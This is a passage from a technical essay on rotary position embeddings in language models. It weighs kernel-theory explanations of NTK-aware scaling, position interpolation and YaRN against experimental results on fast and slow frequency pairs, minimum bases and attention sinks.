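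Mellum 2 had a base of 500,000 before this extension. At that base, the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn, and 29 of the 64 pairs don't complete one in 8,192 tokens. Scaling is still needed with a high base because raising the base leaves more pairs with angles the model hasn't seen. Kojic and colleagues tried leaving the base unchanged and raising it further before choosing YaRN, a recipe they adapted from Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. They trained the extended model on about 117 billion tokens, but after 30 billion its scores on RULER, a set of long-context tests, were within about one percentage point of their final values.

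Other models, such as SmolLM3 and Llama 4 Scout, have no position encoding in some layers. These layers have no rotations to rescale, but they can still get information about order from the causal mask and from the layers that encode position.

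## Whether the kernel theory explains why frequency-aware scaling works

NTK-aware scaling is named after a theory of how fast networks learn, but bloc97 proposed it as a method that needs no training. The argument connecting the theory to the method treats token positions like image coordinates. There are now several competing explanations, some of which concern the slow rotary pairs rather than the fast ones.

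### The case for the kernel account

A token's position is a single number, and Tancik and colleagues showed that a network given a single coordinate struggles to fit fine detail unless Fourier features supply high frequencies. Position interpolation (PI) slows every rotary wave, which removes the highest frequencies from the encoding. If the analogy holds, this reduces the kernel's bandwidth, so neighbouring positions look more alike and the model is slower to learn anything that depends on exact local order.

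A linear model gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Suppose it receives LLaMA's rotary waves as Fourier features of equal amplitude. The eigenvalue for the difference between two neighbouring positions is then the local resolution from the previous section, 1 minus the average of cos ω_i. With PI, this difference takes about 15 times as long to learn at s = 4 and 244 times as long at s = 16. With NTK-aware scaling at s = 16, it takes only about 1.25 times as long.

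In its post on YaRN, EleutherAI writes cautiously that PI "may prevent the model from learning high-frequency features". The YaRN team kept this premise when they replaced PI. In one sentence of the post, EleutherAI instead writes that high frequencies harm the model's ability to capture local relationships, which contradicts the premise and is probably a slip.

### Scaling without training

With frozen weights there are no gradient steps, so NTK theory makes no direct prediction about which rotary frequencies will work best.

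The best reply is that trained weights also depend on the fast pairs. Suppose a head has learned to attend to the previous token. Each pair contributes A cos(ωΔ − ω), which peaks at Δ = 1. After PI with s = 4, the contribution is A cos(ωΔ/4 − ω), which peaks at Δ = 4, so the head attends four tokens back. With NTK-aware scaling, the fastest pair still peaks at Δ = 1, and pair 16 peaks at about Δ = 1.4.

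*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* shows such a shift in a small network. Each training sequence had eight labelled items and a query, and the answer was always near the middle, at a fixed distance from the query. On sequences of 16 items, the network without PI kept attending at that distance. With PI at s = 2, its attention moved towards the middle of the longer sequence. PI therefore helps if the relevant distances grow with the length of the text, and hurts if they stay the same.

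Arithmetic is a case where they stay the same. The same paper tested Llama 2 7B, without further training, on texts made of many short arithmetic problems. PI gave the model some accuracy beyond its training length but reduced accuracy within it. At 16,000 tokens, perplexity on the answers was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would give.

A frozen model clearly depends on its fast-rotating dimension pairs, but the phases it learned and the shape of the waves are enough to explain why. This explanation leads to the same change as the kernel account, so the success of NTK-aware scaling without training can't support a claim about learning speed.

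### The reversal after fine-tuning

The kernel theory describes how networks learn, so it should apply best during fine-tuning. But EleutherAI reports that NTK-aware scaling does better than position interpolation (PI) on longer sequences without fine-tuning, and worse than PI after fine-tuning.

The results in *YaRN* suggest that this reversal depends on length. After fine-tuning at s = 16, NTK-aware scaling still had a lower perplexity than PI at 2,048 tokens, but a much higher one at 32,768. At that length, some of its slow pairs rotate past the angles they reached in pretraining. Pair 48, for example, reaches about 227°, nearly twice its pretraining range.

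The reversal is therefore compatible with the idea that fast waves matter, though it suggests that local resolution isn't what limits the model at long distances. NTK-by-parts, which preserves the fast pairs and keeps the slow ones within their trained range, did better than both methods at both lengths.

A more serious problem for the kernel account is how quickly a model can recover from PI. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for 1,000 steps at s = 16, its perplexity at 2,048 tokens was almost the same as the original model's. Peng and colleagues found more lasting damage after 400 steps. The linear calculation is also crude, because a transformer can enlarge its queries and keys and here starts from trained weights. Still, a 244-fold slowdown is hard to reconcile with the recovery that Chen and colleagues found.

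### Pretraining without the fastest waves

Training from scratch is a cleaner test, because there are no trained heads to disrupt. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, trained versions of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2B with rotation removed from different pairs. The table gives their validation perplexities on two datasets:

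| Pairs that rotate | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the fastest quarter of the frequencies leaves no wavelength shorter than about 63 tokens and makes local resolution nearly 100 times lower. PI at s = 4 causes a much smaller loss of resolution, yet perplexity hardly changed when these frequencies were removed.

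Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, also removed fast waves. Their method, RoPE-ID, rotates half of each head's coordinates and allows no wave shorter than 32 tokens. With 128 coordinates per head, its local resolution is about 0.0013, compared with 0.022 for ordinary RoPE at their base of 500,000. On common-sense tests, RoPE-ID averaged 46.0 with 1 billion parameters and 52.1 with 3 billion, compared with 46.3 and 52.0 for ordinary RoPE. Performance gradually improved as they removed more fast waves, then dropped sharply.

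These are the strongest results against the kernel account. They make it unlikely that losing the fastest waves makes a language model hard to train in general. But they aren't decisive, because average scores could hide difficulty with exact word order, and final scores don't show how fast the models learned.

### Angles outside the trained range

If the fast waves aren't the main problem, the slow ones may be, because at longer distances they reach angles that didn't occur in training. The models that Karypis and colleagues trained with learned frequencies are an unusually clear example.

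In each model, a single pair came to dominate the positional part of the attention scores. In the largest model, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, this pair had a wavelength of 4,170 tokens. Its average contribution was negative or near zero throughout the training range. It turned positive just beyond that range, after half a wavelength (2,085 tokens), and raised the scores of distant tokens.

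Using PI to slow this pair alone, while the fast pairs kept their frequencies, prevented the sharp rise in perplexity. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 8.97, compared with 8.78 when YaRN was applied to all the pairs. Ordinary RoPE models of the same size had no such dominant pair, so the same fix may not work for them.

However, new angles don't always cause failure. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2026) introduced PoPE, an encoding in which a token's content sets only the size of each wave. The phase is a learned constant, whereas in RoPE it depends on the content of both tokens. PoPE models trained on 1,024 tokens worked at up to 10,240 tokens with their frequencies unchanged, even though their slow waves must have reached new angles. They also had lower perplexity there than RoPE models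 fine-tuned with YaRN. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest that RoPE fails because content can shift the phases of slow waves in ways that matter only at longer distances.

### Key and query clusters

Wertheimer and colleagues explain what goes wrong inside an attention head when the angles leave their trained range. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing to retrieve must still attend to some token. Many heads attend to the first token, known as the attention sink.

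In Llama 3 8B, a head's keys form a tight cluster, and its queries form another on roughly the opposite side of the origin. Most scores are therefore negative. The first token's key is very short, so its score is close to zero and usually the highest. If 999 other tokens have a score of −8, a first token with a score of 0 gets 75% of the attention. If the other scores rise to −4, it gets only 5%.

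Rotation spreads the clusters out, and beyond the training length they begin to overlap. More tokens then get positive scores, and the share of attention on the first token falls towards zero. In tests without the rotation, that share stayed stable.

This account leads to two requirements: the clusters must stay partly separate at any length, and their overlap must reach its limit within the training length. RoPE-ID meets the first by leaving half the coordinates unrotated, and the second by making every rotating pair complete at least two turns in training. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of long-context tests, for the 1-billion-parameter models trained on 4,096 tokens:

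| Encoding | 4k tokens | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with every pair completing a turn | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN, no fine-tuning | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 |
| RoPE-ID with a temperature | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 |

Making every pair complete a full turn avoids new angles, but it more than halves the score within the training length. Unrotated coordinates alone don't prevent the collapse either. Combining the two works much better, as the account predicts. But RoPE-ID also uses a temperature that sharpens attention in longer texts. This more than doubles its score at 16,000 tokens, so cluster separation can't be the whole explanation.

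### A minimum base

Xu, Men and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, found another case in which avoiding new angles isn't enough. They extended Llama 2 7B from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens with two sets of frequencies. One used a base of 5 million. The other slowed the pairs gradually, from no change for the fastest to a factor of 8 for pair 44 and all slower ones. Neither produces new angles:

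| | Base of 5 million | Gradual slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy at 15,000 tokens | 33% | 40% |
| Retrieval accuracy at 30,000 tokens | 27% | 0% |
| Local resolution | 0.019 | 0.023 |

The frequencies that preserve more local resolution failed completely at 30,000 tokens, so local resolution is a poor guide to long-distance retrieval. This doesn't contradict the kernel account, which concerns local order.

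Their explanation uses the sum

B(m) = Σ cos ω_i m.

If the coordinates of queries and keys are independent and all have variance σ², a key that resembles the query scores 2σ²B(m) higher on average than a random key at distance m. Where B(m) is negative, the head tends to give random tokens higher scores than matching ones. B(m) is negative at 2,554 distances up to 30,000 for the gradually slowed frequencies, and at none for the base of 5 million.

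Keeping B(m) positive over a whole context requires a minimum base. In the table, the NTK-aware formula starts from a base of 10,000 at 4,096 tokens:

| Context (tokens) | Minimum base | NTK-aware base |
|---|---|---|
| 4k | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 8k | 84,000 | 20,200 |
| 32k | 640,000 | 82,700 |
| 128k | 7.8 million | 338,000 |
| 1M | 510 million | 2.8 million |

This could explain why developers often choose much larger bases than the NTK-aware formula gives. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for a context of 32,000 tokens with six bases between 10,000 and 1 trillion. Perplexity hardly differed, but retrieval accuracy fell sharply when the base was below the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low retrieval accuracy. A model they trained from scratch with a base of 100 and a context of 4,096 tokens could retrieve information from only about the last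 500 tokens.

The bound is only approximate because it weights all pairs equally, which trained models don't. For Llama 2's original context, it gives a minimum base of 27,000, but Meta trained the model with 10,000. Xu and colleagues also note that several layers together can carry information farther than one. Even so, their results are good evidence that slow waves, which a higher base provides, are essential for retrieval over long distances.

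### Phase coherence and numerical precision

*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* derives a minimum base from a different requirement, that the slowest wave must not complete a turn within the context. Otherwise, that wave would encode positions one turn apart identically. For a context of L tokens, the base must therefore exceed L/2π, which is about 652 when L is 4,096.

Avoiding new angles instead requires a small base, at most about 652. The RULER scores show that either choice has drawbacks.

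The paper also argues that the minimum base rises with depth because small misalignments build up from layer to layer. This argument is less convincing, because each layer rotates new queries and keys and doesn't pass the rotation on directly. The paper's evidence comes from comparing its bounds with the successes and failures of released models, but those models also differ in many other ways.

The upper limit on the base comes from numerical precision. If the phase of the slowest wave changes too little between positions, 16-bit numbers may be too coarse to represent the change. A cosine close enough to 1 rounds to exactly 1, but a small sine keeps its relative precision, so the amount of information lost depends partly on how the hardware adds small terms to large ones. On this view, NTK-aware scaling works only between the two limits. The paper describes such scaling as preserving the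 similarity of an attention kernel, but that kernel is not the neural tangent kernel, which compares parameter gradients.

### Which frequencies trained models use

Most trained models don't rely heavily on the fast waves, though the kernel account might lead one to expect them to. Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the query and key in each pair of dimensions in Google's Gemma 7B. These lengths limit how much a pair can add to an attention score. In every layer, the slowest pairs had by far the largest lengths on average.

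A few heads are exceptions. In the first layer, one head attends to the previous token and another to the current one, regardless of what the tokens are, and both rely on the fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without a position encoding can't produce these patterns reliably, because repeated tokens get the same score. The fast pairs are therefore useful, but only a small part of the model seems to need them.

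Many models also have one slow pair with especially large queries and keys. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, predict its position by finding the wave whose cosine varies most over the training context. That wave completes 0.58 of a turn, which gives pair 49 for Llama 2 and 38 for Llama 3. The measured positions average 53.5 and 43.4. The match is loose, since Llama 2's pair 53.5 would complete only 0.29 of a turn, half the predicted amount. The cosine's variance also peaks at just 0.54, against 0.50 for any wave with many turns, too small a difference to explain why models make little use of the fast pairs. The band of large queries and keys forms early in pretraining and stays in nearly the same place after YaRN and other context extensions.

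*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* looks for the explanation in the data. It argues that if the relevant information lies within W tokens, the most useful frequency is π/W, because it gives the sharpest contrast between distances without repeating. The researchers tested this on sequences in which each block of B tokens shared a hidden value. For blocks of 32 to 2,048 tokens, the average frequency that a two-layer network used was about 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. The same architecture used higher frequencies when the blocks were shorter, which suggests that a preference for low frequencies comes at least partly from the data.

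The choice of encoding also affects which frequencies a model uses. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that language models with 124 million parameters used only a few frequencies heavily with RoPE. With PoPE, they used a wider range and relied strongly on high frequencies in every layer except the first. Perplexity was also slightly lower with PoPE, at 21.33 compared with 21.55. When the task was to find the letter a given number of places from another letter, accuracy was 95% with PoPE and 11% with RoPE. PoPE has twice as many frequencies, but the results still suggest that transformers can learn to use high frequencies well when content doesn't interfere with position.

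### Learned frequencies

When Karypis and colleagues made the rotary frequencies trainable, the slow ones changed much more than the fast ones. In their largest model, the dominant pair's wavelength grew from 838 to 4,170 tokens, so the pair went from 2.4 turns in the training context to about half a turn. The pattern was similar across random seeds and model sizes. With a training length of 8,192 tokens, the dominant wavelength rose to about 18,100.

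This seems to conflict with the image networks of Tancik and colleagues, where trainable Fourier frequencies barely moved. But the slow rotary pairs, unlike most image features, complete only a few turns or less than one. The gradient for a frequency sums contributions from every distance between tokens. When a wave makes many turns, these contributions have both signs and largely cancel. In a context of 2,048 tokens, the fastest rotary pair makes 326 turns, so changing its frequency by 1% shifts it by more than three turns at the greatest distance. A wave with less than one turn changes more smoothly, so its contributions are more likely to have the same sign.

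If this is right, fast rotary frequencies aren't necessarily the best ones just because they don't move, since gradient descent may be unable to find better values nearby. The movement of the slow pairs is more informative, and it suggests that the model needs a few well-placed slow waves. Just raising the base to 500,000 gave about 60% of the improvement from learning the frequencies.

### An experiment that would decide

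A decisive test would vary only the fast pairs. In LLaMA, pairs 0 to 16 make at least 32 turns within the pretraining context, so slowing them produces no new angles. One version of the model would leave these pairs unchanged, and another would divide their frequencies by s. Both would treat the other pairs as NTK-by-parts does and get the same fine-tuning. The slow pairs would then rotate identically in both, so new angles could not explain a difference between the versions. The experimenters would also need to check that B(m) stays positive over the same distances.

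Existing comparisons between PI and NTK-by-parts come close to this, though they also change the pairs in between. NTK-by-parts did better in Peng and colleagues' tests, both without training and after 400 steps at s = 16. Both explanations of why the fast pairs matter predict this result. If PI mainly disrupts trained heads, the gap between the methods should close once the heads adjust, and models trained from scratch with the slower frequencies should learn local order at a normal speed. If the kernel account is right, those models should also learn local order slowly, with the delay growing roughly as s².

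Perplexity alone wouldn't be enough, because few predictions may depend on the exact order of neighbouring tokens. The test should also measure accuracy throughout training on a task that does depend on that order. For a small transformer, researchers could compute the NTK on texts that differ only in the order of two neighbouring words. That would show whether slowing the fast rotary pairs reduces the relevant eigenvalues.
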